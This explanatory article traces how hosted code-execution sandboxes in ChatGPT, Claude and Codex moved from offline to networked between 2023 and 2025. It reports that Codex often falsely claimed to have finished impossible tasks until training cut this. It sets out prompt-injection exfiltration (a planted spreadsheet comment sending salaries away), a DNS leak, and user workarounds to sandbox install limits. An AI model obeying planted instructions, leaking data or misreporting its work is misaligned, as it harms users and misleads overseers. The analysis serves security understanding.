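# How hosted AI code execution gained network access, 2023 to 2025

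## What network isolation blocks and how it can be loosened

Hosted code execution is a feature of AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. The assistant writes a program, which runs on the provider's servers instead of the user's machine. People use the feature to analyse data, draw charts, convert files and test software. The program runs in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits what it can read, change and reach. When OpenAI announced its version in March 2023, the sandbox had no internet connection. By the end of 2025, both companies offered products whose sandboxes could connect to the internet, under very different limits.

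Those limits all depart from network isolation, which blocks code in the sandbox from exchanging data with outside computers. Egress is traffic that leaves a sandbox, and most provider settings control it.

### From a question to a result

A language model on its own can only produce text. *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), OpenAI's announcement of the feature, explains that this text may contain useful instructions, but another process has to carry them out. Code runs in a container, a walled-off portion of a server with its own files and programs. The user uploads a file and asks a question. The model writes a program, often in Python, and the provider's software sends it to the container, which runs it and returns the printed output, the finished files or an error message. The model reads the result and either answers the user or writes another program.

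The container is in most respects an ordinary small computer. The programmer Simon Willison examined Claude's on the day Anthropic released it and reported a Linux system with 9 GB of memory, about 5 GB of disk and a standard copy of Python (*My review of Claude's new Code Interpreter*, 2025). Programs on such a machine will use a network connection if there is one.

Suppose a finance manager uploads a confidential salary spreadsheet and asks for a forecast, and the best method needs a Python library that the container lacks. Package managers, such as pip and npm, download and install published software libraries. On a connected computer, one could install the missing library in seconds, but in an isolated sandbox the download fails.

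Network isolation blocks useful traffic as well as harmful traffic. It guards against three kinds of harm: code can bring in untrusted content, such as a library that a criminal has tampered with; it can send out private data, such as salaries uploaded to a stranger's server; and it can affect outside systems, as a faulty script might by submitting the same order to a supplier's website a thousand times. In 2023, OpenAI's stated concern about its code interpreter was the third kind, which it called "unintended side-effects in the real world". Two and a half years later, the concern had shifted from accidents to attackers. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), about the company's programming tool Claude Code, gave the other two kinds as the reasons for network isolation: leaks of sensitive information and downloads of malicious software.

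Of the three blocks, the one on incoming content has the most gaps. The spreadsheet itself brings in content, some of which the manager may not have written. An assistant may also have tools that run outside the container. Willison noted that Claude could fetch a web page with a separate tool and save the text into a container that could not reach the page itself.

### The lethal trifecta

Prompt injection means hiding instructions in content that a model reads, to make it act against its user's wishes. Willison, who coined the term, distinguishes it from jailbreaking, in which the user tries to trick the model into saying something it should not. Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that prompt injection works because everything the model reads ends up in one sequence of text, and models cannot reliably tell which instructions in it come from someone with the right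 to give them. In the spreadsheet, the attack might be a cell comment with instructions for any AI system reading the file to send the salary column to a certain web address.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), a safety document for a product that can browse and run code, lists three possible results of such an attack: the model sends private data to an outside party without authorization (data exfiltration), takes an action the user did not intend, or gives a wrong answer.

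Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the three conditions that together make exfiltration possible, which are that an assistant has access to private data, is exposed to untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. Here the salaries are the private data, the doctored cell is the untrusted content, and a network connection would be the means of communication.

The attack needs private data, untrusted content and a network connection, so removing any one of them stops it. The private data has to stay, because the model can't produce the forecast without the salaries. Untrusted content is hard to keep out, because somebody would have to vouch for every file, web page and library. The network connection is the easiest to remove, because a provider can block it by configuration. The model may still read the planted comment, obey it and write a program that sends the salaries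 away, but when the container runs the program, the connection fails. This protection works even if the model doesn't notice the deception. In *How we contain Claude across products*, Anthropic draws the same distinction in general terms, between training and filters, which shape what an agent tends to do, and controls on its environment, which limit what it can do.

Vendors' own fixes also support this. Willison listed more than a dozen products in which he had seen this kind of theft demonstrated, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to OpenAI's browsing agent Operator in February 2025. He observed that the vendors promptly fixed nearly all of them, usually by closing the route out. His list is one observer's collection, not a controlled comparison. Still, the vendors mostly left the model as easy to trick as before, presumably because an engineer can close a route and then check that it is closed.

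Anthropic's *Create and edit files with Claude*, as it stood in May 2026, says that disabling network access "eliminates this risk entirely", but a note on the same page says that connectors can still communicate whatever the network setting. Connectors let an assistant read or act on a user's outside accounts, such as email or cloud storage. Anthropic's *Cloud environments*, which covers the hosted version of Claude Code, explains that connector traffic travels through Anthropic's servers rather than the sandbox's own network. The stronger claim therefore holds for the code but not for the assistant as a whole. It also assumes that the sandbox doesn't leak. According to *ChatGPT Agent Security Risks*, a page by the security vendor Adversa AI, ChatGPT's network-restricted sandbox had a leak that OpenAI patched in February 2026 after research by the security firm Check Point. Isolation also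 doesn't prevent wrong answers, since a planted instruction to understate next year's salaries would work just as well offline.

### How a proxy enforces a partial limit

A provider that wants to allow limited network access sends all of the sandbox's outbound traffic through a proxy, a program that checks each request against a set of rules and forwards or rejects it. In Claude Code, the proxy runs outside the sandbox, so code inside cannot directly change the rules.

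The most common rule is an allowlist, a list of the only internet domains the sandbox may contact. When pip tries to download a library, the proxy checks the destination against the list and opens the connection only if it finds a match. Willison saw this from inside Claude's container in September 2025, when his requests to two ordinary websites returned error code 403 ("forbidden") but an installation from PyPI, the public repository of Python libraries, succeeded.

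Small details in how rules match site names can change how much access they grant. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* sets out the rules for Codex, the company's programming agent, when it runs on a user's own machine. A plain entry allows one exact host, a wildcard entry allows every subdomain, and a rule that denies a site overrides one that allows it. A wildcard for a web-hosting company could therefore allow access to the sites of all its customers.

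A second kind of rule restricts web requests by their method, a label that marks the type of request. GET is meant for fetching a page or file, while methods such as POST, PUT and DELETE are meant for submitting or changing data. A proxy that allows only GET and similar read-only methods lets code read from a site but not submit its forms.

Encryption makes this rule harder to enforce than an allowlist. Vaughan (2026) explains in *Codex CLI Network Proxy* that on an encrypted connection, the proxy can see which site the code is contacting but not the method. To check the method, the proxy has to decrypt the traffic, inspect it and encrypt it again. The read-only mode blocks encrypted connections unless the operator has turned on decryption, according to *network proxy*, the documentation for OpenAI's open-source Codex proxy.

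Neither rule is as strict as it sounds. The method describes only what a request is for, and the address in a GET request can itself contain data that the receiving server will see. Willison's view is that any tool able to make a web request, even one that only loads an image, can pass on stolen information. When OpenAI limited ChatGPT's browsing tool to GET requests in 2023, it wrote that this "reduces (but does not eliminate)" certain risks. A GET limit is a good defence against unintended orders and deletions, but a weak one against data theft unless an allowlist also controls who receives the requests.

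An allowlist limits which sites code can reach, but not what the code does there. Anthropic learned this from a flaw that outsiders reported in Claude Cowork, its desktop assistant. Private files left the sandbox through a domain that Anthropic had to approve because it was the company's own. Anthropic then added a stricter proxy that passes requests to that domain only if they carry the session's own credentials. It now recommends treating each entry on an allowlist as permission to use every function the site offers.

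### Grades of access

The products of this period fall into six levels of network access, ordered roughly from closed to open. The manager's forecast turns out differently under each level.

OpenAI's original Code Interpreter had *no access* to the network. Under this restriction, the model can't reach the library and has to build the forecast with the software the provider preinstalled in the container, which is often good enough. The salaries are as safe as hosted execution can make them, and the most likely harm is a poorer forecast, whether from a cruder method or a planted instruction.

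*Access during setup only* means that the connection closes before the model starts work. Codex cloud tasks, the hosted form of OpenAI's programming agent, have a setup phase, when a script prepares the environment with full internet access, and an agent phase, when the model takes control and is offline by default. A manager who knows about the missing library beforehand can have the script install it, but one who finds out halfway through has to start again. A tampered library could still get in during setup, and if the spreadsheet were already in the container, the installer could send it out before the agent phase. OpenAI deletes stored passwords and keys before that phase begins, which protects them from the model but not from the setup script. After the connection closes, bad code can still spoil the forecast, but it can't send the salaries out over the network.

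With *restricted downloads*, code can use the network only to fetch certain kinds of file. At its launch in July 2025, ChatGPT agent could use GET requests from its terminal, the command line where it runs code, to download images or certain datasets, such as commonly used government ones. It could download official inflation figures for the forecast, but it could download the library only if the provider counted it among the permitted files. This setting lets in a limited amount of outside content. Each request also sends out a web address, which could contain salary data, so keeping the salaries secret depends on how strictly the provider limits who can receive requests.

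*Package sources only* is the first grade that solves the manager's problem without anyone having to predict which library the forecast will need. The allowlist contains the sites that package managers use, so pip can fetch the library and the forecast runs. However, the model may also install something malicious, and a site that distributes software may also accept uploads. These allowlists can be broader than their names suggest. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, the guide to Codex cloud tasks, listed about seventy domains in its "Common dependencies" preset, including google.com and microsoft.com.

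Under *a chosen list*, the user or an administrator adds domains, such as the company's payroll server or a central bank's exchange-rate page. Anthropic advises cautious organizations to start with the network off, then permit package managers, then add sites as the business needs them. Each added site gives the code access to functions that the administrator may never have examined. OpenAI warns that finding the right domains "might take some trial and error", and that effort gives a busy administrator a reason to allow too many.

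*Unrestricted access* opens all or nearly all of the public internet. Anthropic keeps a legal blocklist even on its "All domains" setting, which it calls the riskiest option. The assistant can install the library, read its manual, pull in live prices and post the result to the company's planning system. All three parts of the trifecta are present, so obeying one instruction in a single cell is enough to expose the salaries. The code can also submit and delete data on other people's servers unless the user limits request types, which Codex allows at any grade of access above none.

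A product's default grade, which a user gets without changing any settings, can differ from the most open grade the product allows. Codex cloud tasks can be given unrestricted internet access, but OpenAI ships them with the agent phase offline, a choice that Willison called sensible when the setting appeared in June 2025. As of May 2026, Claude's file creation feature had network access on by default for the Free, Pro and Max plans and off for new Enterprise customers. Someone with a personal subscription to each service who never changed the settings would therefore have package installation in Claude and an offline agent in Codex.

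## The offline Code Interpreter of 2023

Code Interpreter, the most closed of these products, was one of the first ChatGPT plugins, which OpenAI announced on 23 March 2023. Plugins were tools that ChatGPT could call during a conversation. Outside companies such as the travel agency Expedia and the grocery service Instacart built most of the first ones, which connected ChatGPT to those companies' computers. OpenAI hosted Code Interpreter and a web browser itself, but the code that ChatGPT wrote and ran in Code Interpreter had no network access.

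### From the announcement to the July release

OpenAI described a Python interpreter running in a sandbox, behind a firewall that kept it off the internet. Users could upload files and download the results. The session lasted as long as the conversation, up to a time limit, so each program could build on what earlier ones had left behind. A manager who had asked for a salary forecast could then ask for a chart of it without uploading the spreadsheet again. The disk space was temporary, and OpenAI capped each session's resources, though it gave no figures.

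At first OpenAI offered Code Interpreter only to people from a waiting list. On 6 July 2023 it began a week-long rollout to all subscribers of ChatGPT Plus, its $20-a-month plan, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*. Subscribers had to turn the tool on in a menu of beta features. Latent Space's *Code Interpreter == GPT 4.5*, an essay and recorded discussion from just after the release, gives the number of subscribers as about two million.

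Early reactions were enthusiastic. Pastis (2023), in *Wharton professor says ‘things that took me weeks to master’*, reported that Ethan Mollick, a business professor and early user, said the tool did in seconds what he had spent weeks mastering for his doctorate. But participants in the Latent Space discussion found that when a session timed out, their files disappeared while the conversation stayed on the screen. The model still had access to the conversation, so it kept writing programs for files that no longer existed.

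OpenAI had renamed the tool Advanced Data Analysis by 28 August 2023, when it launched a version of ChatGPT for large companies. The new name suited an offline sandbox, which works best with data the user already has.

### Why OpenAI kept the code offline

OpenAI's worry about unintended side effects is understandable, because the model can revise and rerun a failed program without asking the user. Willison, who had used the tool for months before the July release, told the Latent Space discussion that he had seen it make four or five attempts before it got something right. Offline, the failed attempts wasted only time. If the program were updating a company's payroll over the internet, each failed attempt might change some salaries but not others.

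OpenAI acknowledged that the block on network access made the sandbox less useful, but called it "the right initial tradeoff". The word "initial" left room for change, so OpenAI broke no promise when it later allowed network access. In the same announcement, OpenAI wrote that it was releasing plugins gradually so that it could study how people used them and what went wrong. It didn't say what evidence would justify connecting the code sandbox, or when it might do so.

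For the time being, OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to reach outside services through third-party plugins, which it described as a "safety-first" method. A plugin's developer wrote a specification that listed the requests the model could make and explained what each one did. The user chose which plugins to enable, and ChatGPT then showed the model their documentation. Suppose the manager's payroll company had built a plugin with two functions, one to look up a salary and one to list departments. The model could have used only those two functions, whereas a Python program with an internet connection could have sent any request to any server that would respond.

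A plugin's short list of functions is a good argument for choosing plugins over code with network access, but a plugin can still do harm if one of those functions sends email. OpenAI asked testers inside and outside the company to attack plugins. They found that, without safeguards, plugins could be used to carry out prompt injection, send fraudulent emails and spam, get around safety restrictions and misuse the information that users sent. OpenAI responded by restricting risky plugin behaviour and releasing plugins slowly.

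The announcement described prompt injection as a problem with plugins, while its safety discussion of the code interpreter covered only side effects. Leaving prompt injection out of that discussion made sense only as long as the code stayed offline.

Plugins also reached ordinary subscribers eight weeks before the code interpreter, when OpenAI began rolling them out to Plus users on 12 May 2023. But they did little for people who wanted to run code, since a Python program that needed exchange rates could not get them from a plugin that looked them up. One feature request in the Latent Space discussion was for plugins and the code interpreter to work together.

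### What worked without a connection

In its first user studies, OpenAI found that the tool did especially well at mathematics, data analysis with charts, and converting files from one format to another. In all three, the user supplied the material and the software was already installed. Latent Space counted over 330 preinstalled libraries, including pandas for tables, matplotlib for charts, Tesseract for reading text in images, and PyTorch and TensorFlow for machine learning. Users could upload files of up to 100 MB.

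Willison gave an example from San Francisco, where a Whole Foods supermarket had closed and news reports mentioned a thousand calls to the police in about a year and a half. To find out whether that was unusual, he took a public file of roughly 250,000 police calls and compressed it to get under the upload limit. He gave ChatGPT the coordinates of the shop and of another supermarket of similar size and, in a single prompt, asked it to compare the calls within 500 metres of each and plot them over time. The model chose a formula for measuring distances on the globe, filtered the records and drew a chart, which showed far more calls around the Whole Foods. ChatGPT took about two minutes to do a job that Willison, an experienced data journalist, estimated would have taken him between half an hour and an hour.

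This is one anecdote from an expert who liked the tool, but it shows how the work was divided. Willison had already found the data and looked up the coordinates online himself, so the sandbox needed nothing from the internet.

### What failed, and what users did about it

Willison explained in *Expanding ChatGPT Code Interpreter with Python packages, Deno and Lua* on 30 April 2023 that code run in Code Interpreter could not make web requests or download packages. It therefore could not fetch live prices or weather data, or use any other online service.

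Other failures were harder to foresee. In *Add gitpython and downloadable models to Code Interpreter?*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, one user complained that spaCy and NLTK, two libraries for analysing human language, were installed but didn't work because they couldn't download the language models they needed. A participant in the Latent Space discussion had a table of superheroes and wanted to fill in missing details that he was sure the model could supply. The model tried to do this by writing code, but the code couldn't query a model because the sandbox couldn't contact even OpenAI's own servers.

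One workaround was for the user to relay requests by hand. The program would print a request, and the user would run it on their own computer and paste back the response. Willison said the model sometimes suggested this unprompted, with instructions to copy a command into his own terminal. The process was slow, but the user could check each request before sending it.

Developers publish many Python libraries as "wheels", single files that contain everything needed for installation. Willison discovered that he could add a missing library by downloading its wheel to his own computer, uploading it to ChatGPT and having the model install it. If the library relied on others that OpenAI hadn't preinstalled, he had to upload those too, and the installation lasted only for that chat session. He also uploaded the software that runs JavaScript and Lua, and got both languages to work in a tool meant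 for Python.

OpenAI seems to have disliked this. In July 2023, Willison said in the Latent Space discussion that package uploads no longer worked and that the company had also locked down uploaded programs. He thought the restrictions were pointless. If the container couldn't use the network, and OpenAI already limited its processor, disk and running time, he asked, "what harm could I possibly do?" Another participant guessed that the reason was either safety or cost.

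Willison had a point. Isolation is valuable partly because it lets a provider worry less about what runs inside. But his argument depends on the isolation having no holes, and bringing their own software would help someone find one. A provider that isn't certain of its isolation therefore has a reason to restrict what happens inside it.

The restrictions didn't end the practice. Willison's write-up, last revised in August 2023, notes that uploaded programs still ran if the user persisted, even though the model often claimed they couldn't. In *pip install GPT*, Willison (2024) mentioned that he had been installing libraries from uploaded wheels "for a while now". He also reported in July 2024 that a developer named Nico Ritschel had removed the need to upload them by hand. Ritschel's custom version of ChatGPT fetched libraries through an outside service and saved them to the sandbox's disk.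 Willison hadn't thought this was possible, since the code itself still couldn't make outbound requests. For users who knew about Ritschel's version, the block on incoming software had become little more than an inconvenience.

### Offline tools from Anthropic and Google

Anthropic's first tool of this kind, the analysis tool, worked differently. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic introduces a new feature that lets it write data analysis* (2024) reported on it on 24 October 2024. Claude wrote JavaScript instead of Python, and Willison noted that the code ran in the user's own browser. The tool was therefore not hosted code execution. Anthropic had no container to put behind a firewall, and the user's computer was almost certainly online. Only the browser's rules for web pages could limit what the code contacted.

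Anthropic did not state that the analysis tool was offline in its announcement, *Introducing the analysis tool in Claude.ai*, or in its help page, *Enabling and using the analysis tool*, though people often group the tool with ChatGPT's offline sandbox because the two did similar work. An uploaded data file had to fit within the amount of text that Claude could read at once, whereas ChatGPT could leave a large file on the disk and process it with a program. On 5 November 2025, Anthropic added a note to the announcement saying that it was replacing the tool with hosted code execution.

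In May 2025, Anthropic released a hosted code execution tool for developers building their own products on Claude. *Code execution tool*, Anthropic's documentation from that month, explicitly lists internet access as "Completely disabled for security" and rules out all outbound network requests. The container had 1 GiB of memory and 5 GiB of disk space, and expired after an hour.

The same rule still applied in autumn 2026. By then Anthropic had raised the memory to 5 GiB, extended container life to 30 days and let Claude run system commands as well as Python. It had also preinstalled many more libraries, especially for working with documents, but warned developers that Claude could not install others while running.

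Anthropic kept this tool offline for more than a year after giving Claude's own users a sandbox that could install packages, so being offline was evidently not just an early stage that every product outgrew. One likely reason is that developers can give Claude a second tool that runs code on machines they control, with whatever network access they choose, and manage the risk themselves.

The container's isolation also covers less of the whole system than it used to. Starting with the tool version dated January 2026, code in the sandbox can call other tools supplied by the developer, some of which may contact outside services. Newer versions of Claude's web search and web fetch tools use the sandbox to filter their results, so text from the open web passes through a container that has no internet connection. A developer who wants the protection of an offline sandbox has to check which other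 tools are connected to it.

In June 2023, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced "implicit code execution" for Bard, the chatbot later renamed Gemini. According to Latent Space, it could run simple Python that needed no extra libraries, such as code to add numbers or reverse text, but a month later the example Google had advertised no longer worked. These tasks don't need a network connection, so they don't show whether Google had blocked network access.

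### How well the isolation held

People began testing ChatGPT's sandbox as soon as they had access to it. Several participants in the Latent Space discussion had spent the previous night examining the container, and none reported getting a network connection. Willison suspected that the sandbox was secure and doubted that anyone would find a way through. He didn't think OpenAI would offer it to so many people without being confident in it, and he said that running code in a container with no network connection was no longer particularly difficult.

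In September 2025, Willison still described ChatGPT's tool as having "no access to the internet at all". OpenAI's "initial" tradeoff had by then lasted two and a half years, although the company had loosened other limits and now let users upload files of 512 MB.

The leak that OpenAI finished patching on 20 February 2026 ran through the domain-name system, the internet's address book. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) reports that OpenAI had already identified the underlying problem. Willison's hunch had been wrong, at least about the later sandbox. Check Point gives no start date for the leak, and OpenAI had changed the product substantially since 2023, so the report doesn't show whether the original version had the same flaw. OpenAI had intended the sandbox to have no internet access, but for some period before the fix, data could leave it.

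## Web access through other tools while code stayed offline

A sandbox isolates only the code inside it, even if it has no leaks. The model that writes the code runs outside the sandbox and may have other tools that search the web, read the user's email or place orders. An assistant can therefore have internet access while its code has none. ChatGPT worked this way from 2023, so the effect of later giving its code network access depends on what its other tools could already do.

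### The browsing plugin

OpenAI announced a web browser for ChatGPT on the same day as Code Interpreter and gave the two tools different limits. The browser could read text from live websites, but it could make only GET requests, which ruled out what OpenAI called "transactional" operations, such as submitting forms. OpenAI acknowledged that some risk remained. The browser could still load a page containing planted instructions, or send data out in a URL.

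The browser ran in a service isolated from the rest of OpenAI's systems. Code ran in a separate sandbox, and the model could use both. OpenAI limited the browser's request rate to avoid overloading websites, and ChatGPT showed users which sites it had visited.

For most of 2023, subscribers could not easily combine browsing with Code Interpreter. OpenAI began rolling out browsing to Plus users in May but switched it off on 3 July because it sometimes reproduced the full text of a web page when a user asked for it. It began rolling out Code Interpreter three days later. Browsing returned on 27 September, but users had to pick it from the GPT-4 menu, where data analysis was a separate choice.

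### Several tools in one conversation

In late October 2023, OpenAI stopped requiring ChatGPT users to choose a tool from a menu. The Decoder's *GPT-4 evolves into a more flexible "supermodel" with OpenAI's latest ChatGPT update* reported that GPT-4 could now choose among browsing, data analysis and the image generator DALL-E 3. Until then, users had moved material between tools by hand, for example by copying an analysis from one chat and pasting it into another to have it illustrated, as VentureBeat's *ChatGPT is combining its different abilities into a single Voltron-style chat* described. OpenAI's *Introducing GPTs* (2023) confirmed the change on 6 November and said that users had found the menu "a pain".

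The new arrangement saved users the effort of copying text from one chat to another, but copying had let them see and choose what they moved. Now the model chose what to pass between tools, and a web page it had just read could influence that choice.

Although the code was still offline, web access through ChatGPT's other tools created a new risk to the files in its sandbox. *ChatGPT's New Code Interpreter Has Giant Security Hole*, a 2023 Tom's Hardware article, reported that a malicious web page could get ChatGPT to expose files a user had uploaded. The article acknowledged that the attack, which needed some help from the user, might seem far-fetched, but argued that ChatGPT should not follow instructions from web pages at all.

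In December 2023, OpenAI began to fix another leak, in the way ChatGPT displayed its replies. In *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, Willison (2023) welcomed the fix but found it "a bit weird" because OpenAI had added a safety check on outside content instead of blocking all of it. The leak did not pass through the code sandbox, so a firewall around the code could not have stopped it.

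The November announcement also introduced GPTs, custom versions of ChatGPT that anyone could build. A builder could give a GPT web search, data analysis and "actions", which connected it to outside services much as plugins had. OpenAI suggested linking a GPT to a user's email inbox or having it handle shopping orders, so a single conversation could now include an offline code sandbox, live web browsing and an email account. Users could choose whether to send data to an outside service.

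### Deep research and its offline Python

In February 2025, OpenAI released deep research, a ChatGPT feature that searches the web in many steps and writes a report with citations. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) explains that the model could run Python because some research questions require calculations on data from the web. One example was Sweden's share of the gold medals at the 2012 Olympics.

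According to the card, the Python tool "does not itself have access to the internet" and runs in the same sandbox that ChatGPT already used with GPT-4o. OpenAI explained that a direct connection "without additional mitigations" could create cybersecurity and other risks. Almost two years after the plugins announcement, OpenAI still kept the code offline, even though the code now processed material from the internet. The wording left open the possibility of a connection with other safeguards, and OpenAI provided one five months later in ChatGPT agent.

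To prevent data theft, OpenAI did not let deep research open arbitrary web addresses or construct its own. In its example, a programmer's conversation contains an API key, a secret code that gives software access to a service, and an attacker tries to make the model put the key into a web request. The restriction closed a gap in the 2023 design, because a GET request is a poor way to steal data if the model can't choose what goes into the address.

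OpenAI also trained the model to resist planted instructions, and tested it with attacks in text and images. Its published rates work out to 48 successful attacks in 1,147 attempts before the safeguards and 2 in 1,166 afterwards. All the attacks in these results were meant to change the answer, for example by making the model recommend a website. None were meant to steal data, so the results are little evidence of how well the model would have protected the API key. OpenAI expected some real attacks to be more advanced than its tests.

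Later models combined the tools more closely. OpenAI (2025) reported in its April system card for o3 and o4-mini that the models could search the web and run Python while reasoning about a question. A model could look up a figure, calculate with it and search again based on the result before answering.

### Operator, a browser that could act

OpenAI released Operator in January 2025. It used screenshots, a cursor and a keyboard to control a web browser, so it could fill in forms, book tables and buy groceries as well as read pages. OpenAI had excluded such "transactional" operations from its 2023 browser. Operator needed no networked sandbox for these tasks. In a May addendum about the version based on o3, OpenAI (2025) noted that Operator had no coding environment or terminal of its own.

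OpenAI had kept Code Interpreter offline because of the risk of unintended effects in the real world, and the same risk appeared in its tests of Operator. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) reports a trial of 100 typical tasks without safeguards, in which the model made 13 harmful or annoying mistakes. A user could easily have reversed eight. The other five included an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date. OpenAI trained Operator to ask the user before taking such actions, and estimated that this cut the risk by about 90%.

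A model that can operate a browser may also be able to run code on a computer it reaches through a website. In one test, Operator had to register with a company that rents out computing power and reach the last step of the payment process. It succeeded in six of ten attempts, and in eight of ten when OpenAI gave it more detailed instructions. In two of ten attempts, it also managed to run an existing program on Colab, a website that executes code for its visitors. Operator was bad at writing and editing code through screenshots, so the browser was a weak substitute for a networked sandbox. Still, a provider that keeps its own sandbox offline cannot control the network settings of a computer the model reaches this way.

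### How data crosses without a network connection

Suppose the finance manager's forecast needs last year's inflation figures. The code can't download them, so the model searches the web and opens a page from the statistics office. The page's text becomes part of the conversation. The model then writes a program that includes the twelve monthly figures and runs it in the sandbox. This brings data from the internet into the sandbox without the sandbox making a network request.

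Data leaves by the same route in reverse. The program calculates the average salary in each department and prints the results, which return to the conversation. The model can then put them into a search query, pass them to a plugin or add them to an email. The manager may have requested that email, but if a comment planted in the spreadsheet prompted it, the assistant has leaked the salaries. The firewall can't block the email in either case, because the program makes no outgoing connection.

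OpenAI let outside services deliver files to the offline sandbox through actions in custom GPTs, without passing the contents through the model as text. Willison explained that an action could return up to ten files, which ChatGPT would save to the disk that Code Interpreter used. Nico Ritschel's custom GPT used this feature to bring Python libraries into the sandbox.

A similar arrangement was still in place in January 2026. Willison reported in *What we learned today about this ChatGPT “container” environment* (2026) that ChatGPT's sandbox blocked ordinary web requests from code, while a separate tool could download files from certain public addresses into it. By then the sandbox also allowed package managers to install libraries through OpenAI's servers. Willison wrote in *ChatGPT Containers can now run bash, pip/npm install packages, and download files* (2026) that he could find no documentation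 of the new abilities.

### What the firewall still prevents

A firewall around the code is useful even when the model has a browser, mainly because the model transfers data slowly and visibly. When data travels as text, the model has to write it out. This is practical for twelve inflation figures, but not for the 250,000 police records that Willison analysed in 2023. A program with an open connection could send the whole file in seconds.

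The firewall also prevents code from automating requests. If the model submits orders through another tool, it has to call that tool for each order, and the provider can limit the calls or ask the user to approve them. A faulty script with network access could keep repeating an order before the model saw any output.

Downloaded software is also a danger. In an offline sandbox, a malicious library could get the salaries out only by printing text that caused the model to send them through another tool. With a network connection, the library could send them itself, and the output returned to the model might show no sign of it.

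But these limits protect large files better than small secrets. An API key is usually shorter than a sentence, and the salaries of a small company would fit into one email. The firewall also doesn't protect against false information on a web page. If the page gives the wrong inflation rate, the model will put that rate in its code, and the program will run without errors.

### Connections that the egress setting does not cover

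Turning off network access for Claude's sandbox leaves its connectors working. As of May 2026, Anthropic warns of this on its file creation help page, referring to integrations that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting assistants to outside tools and data. It advises organizations to assess those integrations separately.

The note matters because the page's main warning covers a different route, in which Claude reads private data from a connected source and the sandbox sends it out. Turning off egress blocks that route, but some integrations can write as well as read. If the manager's company has connected Claude to a project tracker that outside contractors use, a planted instruction could lead Claude to copy the salaries into a task there, even with egress turned off.

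OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, from February 2026, describes an optional mode that restricts the assistant as a whole, for people and organizations that need extra protection. In this mode, ChatGPT can browse only stored copies of web pages, so browsing sends no live requests outside OpenAI's network. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Millions of Eligible Users* reported in June 2026 that the mode also disabled or restricted deep research, agent mode, file downloads, some image features and the Canvas editor. The length of that list suggests that little of ChatGPT's outside contact had depended on the code sandbox. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* help page warns that even in this mode, planted instructions in an uploaded file or a stored web page can still make an answer wrong.

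### How much network access for code added

Network access for code created a new risk for people who used Code Interpreter only to analyse their own files, without browsing or connected services. Previously, their data had no intended route from the sandbox to the internet. But fewer people used ChatGPT this way after OpenAI put browsing and data analysis into the same conversation.

The assistant as a whole was already open to every broad kind of harm before OpenAI gave its code network access. Web pages could bring in planted instructions once browsing was released, Tom's Hardware reported in 2023 a way to expose uploaded files, and Operator could send an email to the wrong person. When OpenAI combined deep research, Operator and a terminal in ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it warned that prompt injections could do more damage than in earlier products because the model had more tools at once.

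Network access for code therefore mostly extended an existing exposure, but the extension was substantial. A program could make thousands of requests after a single decision by the model, and third-party software could make requests that the model had never decided on.

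## Codex cloud tasks: from offline work to optional internet access

OpenAI's programming agent Codex works on software projects, nearly all of which depend on libraries written by other people. An entirely offline sandbox would have suited it badly. OpenAI therefore released a design on 16 May 2025 that connected the container to the internet during setup and disconnected it before the model started work. On 3 June, OpenAI gave users the option of leaving the connection on while the model worked.

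OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing Codex* (2025), lists typical tasks such as writing new features, fixing bugs and answering questions about existing code. Each task took between one and thirty minutes, and users could start several at once and do something else while they ran. The model, codex-1, was a version of o3 that OpenAI had trained further on real programming work.

### From repository to pull request

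Suppose the finance manager's company writes its own payroll program and keeps the code on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share software. A developer asks Codex to fix a rounding error in the overtime calculation.

Codex starts a new container and copies in the company's repository, which holds the program's code and change history. A setup script then installs testing tools and the program's dependencies, the outside libraries it needs. Both steps use the internet. OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025), the safety document for the launch, specifies that the model is not yet in control during setup.

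The system then cuts the connection, and the model starts work. It finds the overtime calculation, edits it and runs the program's tests. If a test fails, it can try again. When it finishes, it saves the change inside the container. The developer sees a diff, which lists the changes line by line, and a log of the commands the model ran. She can ask for revisions, copy the change to her own machine or turn it into a pull request, a proposal on GitHub to merge the change into the main code.

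This order allows network access in the part of the task that a person planned. The developer decides what the setup script installs and can read the script before it runs. Nobody can read the agent phase's commands in advance, because the model chooses each one as it works, and its choices depend on the text it has just read.

The drawback is that Codex can't download anything the setup script missed. If the best fix for the rounding error needs a newer version of a library, the model has to use the old one or give up. In early testing, OpenAI found that when Codex was given an extremely difficult or impossible task, such as changing code that didn't exist, it would often claim to have finished. OpenAI trained the model to report missing files and other unexpected conditions, and on artificial examples the rate of honest reports rose from 15% to 85%. OpenAI doesn't connect this problem with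 the lack of a network, but a model that can't download anything is more likely to find something missing.

### Why the model doesn't get the passwords

Setup often needs credentials. The payroll program may use a private library on the company's own server, and the script has to log in to download it. Codex lets users store passwords and keys as "secrets". According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, as of May 2026, secrets are available only during setup, and Codex removes them before the agent phase starts.

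OpenAI gives no reason for this rule, but a good one is that the model no longer needs the login once the private library is in the container, and leaving it there would expose it to theft through a planted instruction. A stolen login can do more damage than a stolen file because it may open systems whose contents were never in the container, and it works until the company notices the theft and cancels it.

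A model can also leak a key without any network connection, by printing it in the log or writing it into the code it proposes. If the repository is public, anyone could read the key once the developer merged the change. Removing the secrets prevents this too, whether the cause is an attack or carelessness. It still works when a user turns on internet access for the agent phase.

The rule covers only credentials that the user has stored as secrets. A key left in the repository stays in the container with the rest of the code. The rule also blocks some legitimate work, such as a test that has to log in to a live service while the model is running, unless the developer puts the credential somewhere the model can read it. OpenAI still lists the theft of secrets among the dangers of internet access, presumably because of cases like these.

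### The case for cutting the network

In the system card, OpenAI identified four risks particular to Codex. A user might ask it to do something harmful, it might obey a prompt injection, it might make a mistake, or it might falsely claim to have completed a task. OpenAI listed "network sandboxing" as a mitigation for all of these except false claims. None of the other measures, including safety training and review by the user, covered all three.

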